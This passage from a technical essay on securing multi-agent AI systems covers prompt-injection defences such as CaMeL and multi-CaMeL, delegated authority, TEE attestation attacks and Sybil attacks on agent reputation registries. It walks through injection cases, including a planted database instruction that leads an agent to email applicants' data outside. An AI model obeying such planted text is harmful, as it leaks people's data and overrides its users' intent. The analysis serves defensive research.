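| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
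| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With better models, fewer tasks fail under FIDES's policies. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But a more capable model won't recover many of the banking tasks, because they require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent.

The drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, since they normally decide each step from what they see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a branching plan in advance for whatever the screen might show. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without this protection, the protected version completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an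 undefended agent. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into a branch that the plan already contained.

Attackers can also mislead an agent with false data that contains no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies. Ordinary policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%. CaMeL's strictest mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects which branch a program takes, stopped all the attacks, but complete policies are hard to write for real systems.

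A supplier can also use false data to win votes. A policy might allow an answer as small as a yes-or-no vote, and restrictions on data flow can't make that vote correct, just as permissions couldn't make a backdoored reviewer's answer correct. The manufacturer should rely on the restrictions for payments, but it still needs models that are hard to fool for votes.

### Protected agents in an unprotected group

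CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2, and planted a hostile instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of some applications. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, since neither planning model received the instruction. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into a written request to a notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model processed the instruction as part of a trusted request and added an email that sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

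The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also showed that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, the guarantee fails for any such hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Policies on individual tool calls, which the experiment did not use, might still block a particular theft, but the attacker can still change the plan.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into instructions, which come only from trusted text, and data, which is hidden from the receiving planning model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is a benchmark average, so it offers little assurance against an attacker who knows about the boundary and targets it. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks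 completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

### Authority that shrinks and can be withdrawn

At Tymshare, in the purchasing network and in the three-agent experiment, someone with little authority caused an action that required a lot of it. To prevent this, an agent that delegates a task should pass on only permissions that it holds itself and that the task needs. If the orchestrator can prepare payments of up to £50,000 to any approved supplier, it might allow a child agent to prepare one payment of up to £8,000 to one supplier before Friday. The child can pass on that permission or a narrower one. Software again has to enforce these limits. No descendant can then do more damage through its own permissions than its parent could, however long the chain grows and whatever its members read.

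This rule wouldn't have stopped the false bank details, which travelled from a weaker agent to a stronger one. When information moves that way, the limit has to follow the information. An action should carry no more authority than the least trusted source that determined it. A trade directory has no authority over anyone's bank details, so a payment to an account number taken from it should fail, no matter who signed the review. The rival's own registered agent, or a person who telephones the rival, would have to confirm the change. FIDES applies this principle within one agent when it combines labels, and multi-CaMeL passes the necessary labels between agents.

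There also has to be a way to end permissions. Suppose the manufacturer discovers at noon that a reviewing agent read a hostile page at nine. By then the agent may have created child agents, and they may have created more. Cancelling the agent's own permissions achieves little if its descendants hold independent copies. Each permission should therefore depend on the one it came from, and the gateway that carries out actions should check the whole chain every time. Cancelling one permission then disables every permission derived from it. Short expiry times help when a gateway can't reach the authority that issued the permission.

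Content stored in memory is harder to withdraw. Yang and colleagues found in *SoK* that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread, and they list how to revoke authority that has already spread as an open problem. A child agent that inherited the hostile notice at nine still has it at noon, perhaps reworded in a summary that two other agents have since read. If nobody recorded where each note came from, the safest course is to delete all the descendants and restart from a copy of the memory saved before nine.

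## Malicious operators and hosts, from mobile agents to confidential computing

Signatures, permission checks and data labels all rely on software running on somebody's computer. In the purchasing network, the hosting company owns those computers. An attacker who controls them can write a false notice straight into a reviewing agent's memory, without having to plant it in a trade directory and fool the agent into believing it.

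Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s while working on mobile agents, programs that could pause on one machine, move to another over the network and resume there. Somebody with a slow connection might send an agent to compare prices at several online shops, then reconnect later to collect the results. These agents contained no language models, but their designers wanted some of them to spend money, and each shop would run the agent on its own computer.

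### What a host can do to an agent

Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán (1998) explained in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* that a visiting agent was in a weak position. A shop hosting the agent could read the highest price it would pay, or change its code and data. The shop could also feed the agent invented offers, resetting it after each one, to see how it reacted. That would work even if the shop couldn't understand the code.

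*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999; NIST SP 800-19) sorts threats into four categories by who attacks whom. It uses "platform" for the environment in which agents run. NIST withdrew the guide in 2018 because computing had become much more complex, but the four categories still fit the purchasing network.

| Category | Example from 1999 | Example in the purchasing network |
| --- | --- | --- |
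| Agent against platform | A visiting agent uses up the machine's computing power | A supplier's agent floods the registry with requests |
| Platform against agent | A host changes "sell" to "buy" in an agent's message | The hosting company edits a reviewing agent's memory |
| Agent against agent | An agent poses as a well-known vendor to obtain card numbers | A hostile reviewer lies to its colleagues |
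| Outsiders against the platform | Somebody intercepts a "buy" order and replays it | An attacker at the relay replays an old vote |

An agent can't prevent its platform from attacking it, though it may be able to detect the attack. Its owner can sign the code so that any change to it can be detected. Jansen and Karygiannis knew of no general way to detect changes to an agent's working data, since the host might be running the agent on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) altered to return false results. One partial defence required each host to log the agent's steps, which the owner could check by repeating them. This took a lot of resources in 1999, and it is awkward for language models, which can give different answers to the same question.

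Jansen and Karygiannis also suggested splitting the work between two agents. One travels and only looks at prices, while the other stays at home, holds the signing key and completes the purchase. The manufacturer could do the same by renting machines for its reviewing agents and keeping the payment key on its own computer. Today's agents seldom travel, but if they run on rented machines, their owners have the same problem.

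### Running a program without reading it

In 1998, Sander and Tschudin proposed that a host could run a program without being able to understand it. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle describe the general scheme in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* (2003). The owner encrypts a function and sends it to the host, which applies the encrypted function to its own data and returns a result that only the owner can decrypt.

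Suppose the manufacturer's secret rule for scoring an offer is 3x + 5, where the host supplies x. Some encryption schemes let anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, without decrypting anything. The manufacturer encrypts the 3 and the 5 and sends them to the host. If x is 10, the host multiplies the encrypted 3 by 10, adds the encrypted 5 and returns the result, which the manufacturer decrypts as 35. The host does the arithmetic without learning the rule or the score.

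The 1998 method worked only for polynomials, which are formulas like this one, and very few useful agents can be written that way. In 2009, Craig Gentry showed how to compute any function on encrypted data, but doing so is still far slower than computing on unencrypted data. Because a large language model performs billions of operations for every word it writes, this slowdown has kept encrypted computation from being widely used for agents.

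Speed is one obstacle. Another is that a host that can see the answer can try one input after another until it works out the rule. An agent that accepts or rejects offers on the host's machine lets the host do this. The host can also refuse to run the program.

Sander and Tschudin also proposed the undetachable signature, a related idea that has held up better. Claessens and colleagues describe a later version that uses RSA, a common signature method. The customer turns its identity and its requirements, such as a price limit, into a number h. It signs h with its private key d, which gives k = h^d (all arithmetic is modulo a public number n). The agent carries h and k but not d. A shop turns its bid into a number x, then computes h^x and k^x. Since k^x = (h^x)^d, k^x is a valid signature on h^x.

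So the shop can get the customer's signature on its bid, but only in a form tied to the customer's requirements. Even if it steals everything the agent carries, it cannot produce a signature for a purchase above the limit, provided that whoever checks the signature also checks the limit.

### The deployer, the hosting company and the insider

The phrase "malicious operator" covers parties with very different powers. A deployer, the organisation that puts an agent into service, can turn it against the people who use it. A travel site could tell its booking agent to recommend whichever hotel pays the most commission. In the purchasing network, the manufacturer could tell its orchestrator to show a favoured supplier the other suppliers' prices. It wouldn't have to break into anything, because it is entitled to write the orchestrator's instructions. It could also use false identities, inventing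 suppliers to push prices down. Malicious deployers get little attention. Reid and colleagues, for example, explicitly leave out failures in which a human principal breaks the governance rules the parties agreed.

The hosting company controls the machines but not the agents' instructions. It can copy keys, read offers, restore an agent from an old snapshot or switch it off. Unlike the manufacturer, it has no business reason to read the reviewers' instructions, so encryption can in principle prevent it from doing so.

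An insider works for one of these firms and misuses access that the job requires. Wilhelm and colleagues thought such abuse was especially hard to discover because few people are involved, and hard to punish because a court must decide whether to pursue the employee, the company or both.

Insiders have already changed the instructions of a deployed AI system. In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI said that early on 14 May somebody had bypassed its normal review and made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic. Three months earlier, xAI had blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

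Nobody had to alter the model's weights, and every message from Grok did come from Grok. Users noticed because the answers were bizarre. A corrupt employee of the manufacturer would instead write an instruction to favour one firm slightly when two offers were close, which users probably wouldn't notice.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor its answers around the clock. Review is the most useful of these for the manufacturer, and it matches Lampson's rule that fraud should require at least two people. The software that starts an agent can enforce this by refusing any instructions that lack two signatures. But an administrator with full control of the machine can replace that software, so the check has to run where the administrator can't change it.

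### Sealed hardware and attestation

Wilhelm and colleagues proposed such a place in 1998. Each shop would buy a computer that even its owner could not open or inspect. The computer would generate a private key that never left it, and its maker would certify the matching public key. A customer would check the certificate and encrypt the agent with the public key, so the shop could load the agent into the computer but do nothing else with it.

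They also found that a host could cheat by running the same agent twice. Suppose an agent carries the details of two credit cards and will reveal only one. The shop saves a copy of the encrypted agent, runs the original and gets the first card's details. Then it loads the saved copy, claims to accept only the other card, and gets those details too. To stop this, the device needs a clock and a small permanent memory that records which agents have already run.

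In 2003, Claessens and colleagues considered this kind of hardware too costly for many applications. Intel and AMD now build a version of it, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), into their server processors. Running work inside a TEE is called confidential computing. In the standard threat model, according to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), the attacker controls all of the host's system software, including its operating system and firmware. Hardware attacks are out of scope.

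A reviewing agent could use a TEE as follows:

1. The hosting company starts a virtual machine for the agent. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that stays on the chip.
2. As the code loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, called a measurement.
3. The manufacturer sends a new random number and asks for a report. The hardware puts the number and the measurement into a report and signs it with a key that the chipmaker has certified. This signed report is the attestation.
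4. The manufacturer checks the signature and the random number, which rules out an old report. It then compares the measurement with one that it computed from its own copy of the code.
5. If everything matches, the manufacturer sends the agent's keys and confidential files, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read them.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, lists what must still be trusted: AMD and its firmware, the cryptography, the program running inside, and the restraint of whoever has physical possession of the machine. The system is attractive because its security claim holds even if the rest of the cloud provider's systems are hostile.

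The primer also warns that attestation proves which code was loaded, not that the code is correct. A reviewing agent in a perfect TEE can still obey an instruction hidden in a brochure. If the agent fetches its standing instructions from a separate server after it starts, the measurement doesn't cover them, so an insider can change them without changing the attestation. The manufacturer should therefore include the instructions in the measured code, or have the measured code reject any that lack the right signatures.

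### The physical attacks of October 2025

In the month to 28 October 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the server's memory and its slot. The prices come from KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works; SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; and a summary in *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), who built that attack.

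| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | What the attacker gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic to DDR4 memory | The attestation key for SGX, an Intel TEE |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic to the newer DDR5 memory | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

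They exploit the same weakness, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces to the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who can't decrypt anything can still see when a value repeats. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers. The researchers explain that Intel made the change to raise encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

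TEE.fail uses those repetitions to recover a signing key. To sign a report, Intel's software picks a secret one-time number and processes it a few bits at a time, reading one entry from a small table for each group of bits. The interposer records the encrypted form of every entry, then detects which one the software reads. This reveals the one-time number piece by piece. Anyone who has that number and the finished signature can calculate the signing key, so the attack needs only one signature.

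With the key, an attacker can sign a report for a machine that has no protection. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also got past NVIDIA's check for graphics processors, which run most large AI models, by presenting an attestation from somebody else's computer. In the purchasing network, the manufacturer would see nothing wrong at step 4 and would send its keys at step 5 to an ordinary computer that the attacker can read.

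TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. This requirement rules out an attacker who has only physical access, such as a cleaner who attaches a circuit board, but a hosting company controls both the operating system and the machine.

Intel (2025) responded to the first two attacks by repeating its 2021 statement that its memory encryption was never meant to resist attackers with physical access. It added that a mode on some newer processors gives extra protection against the trick Battering RAM uses. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the third attack. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. New firmware can't fix the problem in existing chips, because the encryption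 engine is part of the hardware.

The chipmakers are right that they broke no promises, since their threat models exclude attacks by whoever holds the machine. But many customers use TEEs precisely so that they don't have to trust the operator, and they get much less protection than they thought they had. Chuang and colleagues found this gap in several blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine at home if its attestation looked valid.

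Two later attacks don't need physical access. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. The modified firmware misdirects data inside the processor while the processor is setting up the table that controls access to protected memory. The table stays blank, so the host can read and alter a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation. AMD acknowledged the flaw. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. These attacks do break the promise, but unlike the memory weakness, they depend on particular mistakes.

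One response to the physical attacks is to prove where a machine is. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the verifier matches the usual attestation with a second one, signed by the cloud provider, to confirm that the hardware is in the provider's data centre. This helps against a supplier that runs its agent on a server in its own office, but not against the hosting company, which is now part of the trusted base. KU Leuven also names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server.

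### Proofs of inference and public logs

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't depend on the hardware. The manufacturer holds a fingerprint of the model it wants. The host runs the model and produces a short proof that this model produced this output from this input. In one common design, software records each step of the computation as a set of equations, and the proof shows that all the equations hold. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation.

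In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use such proofs to show that an agent is running its registered code for its registered user, who is identified by biometric data. They report that checking a proof takes milliseconds. Producing one takes longer, particularly when it has to cover a language model. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. If each review took 20 calls to a model of that size, seven reviewers would need as much as 35 hours of proving for every offer. Newer provers are faster, but the best commercial models are much larger, so for now the manufacturer could at most ask for proofs of a few important decisions.

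A proof of inference doesn't keep secrets from the host, which has to see the offer and the instructions to run the model. It also doesn't show that the offer was genuine. A dishonest host could change the price in an offer, run the correct model on it and supply a valid proof. To prevent this, the proof has to cover the supplier's signature on the offer.

Public logs are much cheaper. The operator posts a cryptographic hash of every version of its code and instructions to a list that many parties copy, so it can't change an old entry unnoticed. If an employee changes a reviewing agent's instructions, either the change appears in the log or the running version doesn't match any entry. But detecting a mismatch requires knowing which version is running. Readers of Grok's published instructions, for example, can't tell from the text what the live system received. An attestation can connect the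 running version to the log if its measurement has to match an entry.

| Method | What it can show | What the customer still has to trust | Does it hide data from the host? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | Which code a machine loaded | The chipmaker, and anyone who can touch the machine | Yes, while the hardware holds |
| Proof of inference | That a given model produced this output from this input | The source of the input | No |
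| Public log | Which versions the operator has announced | The operator's word about which version is running | No |

A fingerprint would do little to help a supplier find out whether the orchestrator leaks prices, and the manufacturer won't want to publish its purchasing rules. *Attestable Audit* (2026) addresses this conflict by having a program inside a TEE examine the confidential software and certify that it has some property. Outsiders see only the certificate. This is promising for properties that a program can check, such as which servers the orchestrator can contact, but it is much harder to certify that a page of English instructions treats suppliers fairly.

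### Binding operators by law

A sceptic could say that these protections only shift trust from one party to another. Wilhelm and colleagues conceded that their sealed computers replace trust in the shop with trust in the device's maker. *Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral third party host the hardware, because a developer could forge its own certificates and a hostile host could steal the developer's code. If the manufacturer has to trust some company anyway, it could skip the cryptography and choose a reputable hosting company, sign a contract with heavy penalties and send in auditors, much as businesses already do with banks and accountants.

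Wilhelm and colleagues objected mainly that penalties deter only those who expect to be caught. Physical attacks on TEEs make this problem worse, since KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace. A court can order a hosting company to repay stolen money, but punishment comes too late once a rival has learned a supplier's prices. Wilhelm and colleagues also argued that moving trust from shops to the makers of sealed devices can be worthwhile in itself, because a few hundred makers would be easier to inspect than millions of shops.

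The legal argument is strongest when the adversary is a large hosting company, which has a reputation to lose and assets to seize, and against which current TEEs give no firm protection anyway. It is also strong when the adversary is the deployer, because a TEE will run an instruction to cheat suppliers if the manufacturer loaded it. Somebody therefore has to forbid the instruction and then look for it. Attestation can help the auditor by showing that the version on the machine is the one the auditor read.

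The law is weakest against an unknown supplier in another country, who may have no assets to seize. If that supplier owns the server, it can now forge attestation, the intended safeguard for such cases, with $1,000 of equipment. A manufacturer that needs to know what code a supplier's agent runs should require the agent to run at a cloud provider both sides accept, and ask for proof of where it runs as well as what code it runs.

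The manufacturer can also avoid depending on any single host. If one company hosts all seven reviewing agents, it controls all seven votes, even if the agents use different models. The manufacturer should therefore limit each host to three seats, as it does each model. For payments, Claessens and colleagues suggest dividing the signing key among agents on different hosts, so that a minimum number of agents must cooperate to sign. With three hosts and a minimum of two, one dishonest company can't pay itself or steal a usable key, but it can still read every offer its machines process.

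## Sybils, from peer-to-peer networks to agent markets

Limiting each host and each model to three seats works only if the manufacturer can tell when two seats belong to the same party. Every bound on the number of hostile members has the same weakness, because an attacker who can join under many names can exceed it.

The peer-to-peer networks of around 2000 relied on strangers in this way, keeping copies of a file on several people's computers in case one person was hostile. Douceur pointed out in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that the extra copies are useless if one person is posing as all the strangers. A colleague suggested the name, which comes from a book about a woman said to have many personalities.

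### Douceur's result and its conditions

Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, a stranger can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that no large system can meet. His model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives and everyone has sound cryptography. Signatures still don't prevent the attack, because one person can generate a thousand keys and sign correctly with all of them.

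The remaining option is to set applicants tasks that one party couldn't complete all at once. A registry might send each applicant a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and accept only answers that arrive within that minute. An attacker with the computing power of a thousand ordinary computers can still pass as a thousand applicants. Tests of storage or bandwidth have the same limit.

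Timing matters too. If the registry tests applicants one after another, an attacker can reuse a single computer for every test and collect identities without limit. The registry therefore has to test everybody at once. (Storage is a partial exception, because the registry can keep asking members for samples of the data it gave them. But the test works only if that data fills most of each member's disk.)

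Letting members vouch for newcomers makes Sybil attacks easier. Suppose the registry admits anyone whom three members vouch for. An attacker who gets three identities past the tests can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer gains if the members test newcomers at different times. If there are 30 honest members, the attacker can present one identity to the first three, a second to the next three, and so on, until three honest members have vouched for each of ten identities.

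A system without an authority can keep Sybils out only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are hostile parties. Douceur thought it unreasonable to assume these conditions in a large system and impractical to enforce them. Equal resources are especially unlikely among AI agents, since one may run on a laptop and another in a rented data centre.

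The manufacturer isn't in this position, because it runs its own registry and so is the central authority. It can reserve all seven reviewing seats for agents it built, so no outsider can fill one with a Sybil. It has a harder time with suppliers, because it doesn't know them. Douceur also warned that many systems depend on an authority without their designers realising it. If the registry admits one agent per web domain, for example, it relies on the companies that sell domains, and those companies will sell forty domains to one customer.

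### What extra identities do to a vote

Suppose the manufacturer lets outside agents join its seven honest reviewers, who count the votes among themselves. If three Sybils join, the panel has ten members, and the Byzantine bound allows for three traitors. A fourth Sybil brings the panel to eleven, but the bound still allows for only three traitors, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The fourth identity costs the attacker about as much as the third, but the manufacturer needs two more honest reviewers for every extra Sybil it wants to withstand. It would need 81 honest reviewers to withstand forty Sybils. With signed votes and a known limit on delay, the original seven could withstand six Sybils, but the attacker could add a seventh for no more than the price of each of the others. If the manufacturer leaves the number of votes a supplier needs at four, four Sybils can choose the supplier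 by themselves.

Sybils can also influence a vote without holding any seats. If one firm submits three absurdly high bids under other names, its own inflated bid will look cheap to honest reviewers.

### How many parties are behind the agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon reported about 1.5 million registered agents. In early February the security firm Wiz found the site's database exposed and counted about 17,000 human owners in it, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Moltbook neither limited how many agents one person could register nor checked that an agent was an AI program. Owning 88 agents isn't an attack, but a dozen people with that many each could post a thousand approving comments, all from different accounts.

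More money is at stake in ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on public blockchains (shared ledgers that anyone can use and no single party controls). Agents use it to look up unfamiliar agents before dealing with them. It defines one registry for identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of agents' work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every identity and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They found no working registry of independent checks on any of the three.

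| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

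Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from a common source. This is good evidence of common control but not proof, since a platform could fund accounts for unrelated customers. Groups of linked accounts also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which points to automated reviewing. Not all of them were inflating their own agents' scores, though. On Ethereum the flagged ratings raised the typical affected score by 11 points, but on BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by about 9.

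The registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The software also sets almost no limit on the size of a rating. One agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

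Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 stops that trick but not the attack. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more of 100 to raise its average to 90. At the price on Base, that costs less than three cents, and the median agent needed only one more rating. Using the median instead of the average would force an attacker to supply about half the ratings. Even for the agent with 1,552 ratings, that would cost about four dollars at the same price.

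The ERC-8004 specification warns that unfiltered average scores are open to Sybil attacks. It requires anyone requesting a score to choose which reviewers to count, and relies on other services to work out which reviewers are credible. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

### Why a universal score can be copied

Could a cleverer formula fix the scores? Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric formula can be Sybil-proof. A formula is symmetric if it looks only at the pattern of who trusts whom, so that swapping members' names doesn't change the scores. (A formula that gives everybody the same score is a useless exception.)

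Suppose a registry scores suppliers from the recommendations they give each other. An attacker registers a false twin of every member and has the twins recommend each other exactly as the real members do. The best supplier's twin then has the same position among the twins as the best supplier has among the real members, so a symmetric formula must give the two equal scores.

Software could copy a whole network quickly, but an attacker may not need to. Loiseau (2016) includes a stronger version of the theorem in the *Network Economics* lecture slides, under which every symmetric formula is vulnerable even if the attacker may add only one identity. PageRank, which Google developed for ranking web pages, is one such formula.

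The solution is to measure trust from one participant's position in the network instead of using a universal score. The manufacturer knows which suppliers it has dealt with, and no attacker can forge that experience. In the false-twin attack, all of the manufacturer's own dealings are with suppliers in the real half of the network.

Maximum flow is one way to measure trust from a starting point. It treats each relationship as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and calculates how much could flow from the manufacturer to a given supplier. Suppose the manufacturer's trust can reach a hostile firm through only two pipes, each with a capacity of £5,000. The firm can create a thousand Sybils and connect them to one another with pipes that can carry millions, but none of them can receive more than £10,000, because everything has to come through the first two pipes.

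This stops an attacker from raising its own score, but Loiseau notes that it doesn't protect rankings. Suppose the attacker scores 10 and a rival scores 15, of which 10 flows through the attacker. The attacker can overtake the rival by withdrawing its trust, which cuts the rival's score to 5. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, call maximum flow safe for rankings too, because no Sybil can score higher than the attacker who created it. That is true, but it doesn't stop the attacker from lowering others' scores.

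Stannat and colleagues raise a more serious problem. Fifty Sybils behind the same two pipes can each have a score of £10,000. A buyer who checks each Sybil separately and trusts it up to its score could lose £500,000. So a score can limit the loss on one deal without limiting the total loss across all the Sybils.

### Anduin: ranking by past payments

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applied maximum flow to online marketplaces, using records of past sales. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to AI agents that buy services from strangers. The whole *Anduin* team did this work at Circle, which issues the digital dollars used in most of these purchases.

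Their data come from x402, a protocol in which a server answers a request with a price and the agent resends the request with a signed payment. Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, they recorded about 66 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

Anduin ranks providers that a buyer hasn't used before. It starts with the providers the buyer has already paid, finds other buyers who paid the same providers, and looks at where else those buyers spent money. An attacker's Sybils can pay one another and lose little more than the transaction fees. But to be linked to a particular buyer, they have to pay providers that the buyer uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back.

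Ramji and colleagues tested three versions. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4. Two other buyers have paid that service $8 and $1, and each has paid the same amount to a new provider.

- Plain maximum flow gives the new provider a score of 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4 link.
- The summed version gives each of the other buyers a separate copy of that link. One contributes 4 and the other 1, so the score is 5.
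- The amplified version pools the two copies into a single link of $8, all of which the bigger spender can use. The score is 8.

In all three versions, an attacker's provider cannot score more than the attacker's Sybils have paid to providers that the buyer already uses. If they have paid $50, the score is at most 50, however many Sybils there are.

The next table compares these versions with three simpler rankings. The costs are for reaching the given position in the lists of all 813 buyers in the test, who had spent a total of $41,331 in 90 days. The last column shows how often each ranking gave first place to the new provider that a buyer later chose.

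| What the ranking counts | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place | Correct first choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All payments to the provider | $217,539 | $848 | 3.7% |
| Spending by buyers with a provider in common | $0.02 | $0.02 | 12.1% |
| Number of buyers with a provider in common | $358 | $100 | 23.2% |
| Plain maximum flow | $4,673 | $1,701 | 4.8% |
| Summed flow | $4,330 | $961 | 20.0% |
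| Amplified flow | $8,259 | $1,145 | 22.8% |

Counting all payments makes first place look secure only because an attacker would have to pay 12.8 million transaction fees to overtake the leader. A place in the top ten is cheap, and the ranking predicts badly. Ranking by spending fails completely, because a Sybil can make one tiny payment to a shared provider and then pay a large sum to its owner's service, and the owner keeps the money. Counting buyers forces the attacker to use many Sybils, but each costs only a few cents. Amplified flow predicts about as well as counting buyers, and taking first place costs 23 times as much.

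A cost of $8,259 may not deter an attacker. It is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, but an attacker doesn't have to target all of them. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place in its list cost $291. An attacker who then won even 3% of that buyer's future spending, and delivered nothing, would make a profit. The Sybils' payments to honest providers also buy real services, which the attacker may be able to use.

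Anduin also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already uses, which is a big assumption in a market where the median payment is one cent. An attacker can become a known provider by selling the buyer something cheap and delivering it properly. Its Sybils can then pay that provider as much as they like, since the money returns to the attacker. Plain maximum flow would limit the damage to the amount the buyer had paid that provider. Amplified flow, the most accurate version, depends most on the assumption. It would not keep the damage within that limit, because it adds another copy of the buyer's link for every Sybil that has paid both services.

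The ranking also can't help a buyer with no history, and it leaves a new provider unrated until a suitable buyer has paid it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved providers, which means trusting whoever approves them. The test covered a small part of the market. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days, and the 813 buyers tested were those whose first new provider in that time was an established one.

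### AgentValve: limiting the total loss

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) addresses the problem of fifty Sybils that each look safe. It also gives every trust relationship a limited capacity, but uses up that capacity as payments go through. A program on the blockchain lets a payment proceed only if there is enough free capacity between buyer and seller, and reserves that capacity at the same moment. The program releases the capacity for later payments if the buyer is satisfied, and removes it permanently if the buyer complains.

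In the example with two pipes worth £5,000 each, the fifty Sybils can now take at most £10,000 between them. Once buyers have lost that much, no more payments can get through unless someone honest extends more trust to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues ran attacks with up to 10,000 Sybils, and losses stayed within the limit.

Reserving capacity creates a new attack. A hostile buyer could pay its own Sybils along routes that pass through honest members, complain each time, and destroy capacity that honest buyers need. AgentValve makes this expensive in two ways. First, the buyer gets capacity into the honest part of the network only by paying honest sellers and rating them positively, and every complaint uses up some of that capacity. Second, AgentValve limits the length of routes. With a limit of five links, for example, the buyer can destroy at most four dollars of capacity between honest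 members for each dollar it pays honest sellers.

Anduin and AgentValve protect against different things. Anduin works from past payments, so sellers don't have to adopt anything, but it doesn't limit how much a buyer loses after choosing badly. AgentValve limits the loss, but the parties have to send their payments through it, and approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21. That is reasonable for an order of machine parts, but it is 4 to 21 times the price of the one-cent purchases typical of x402.

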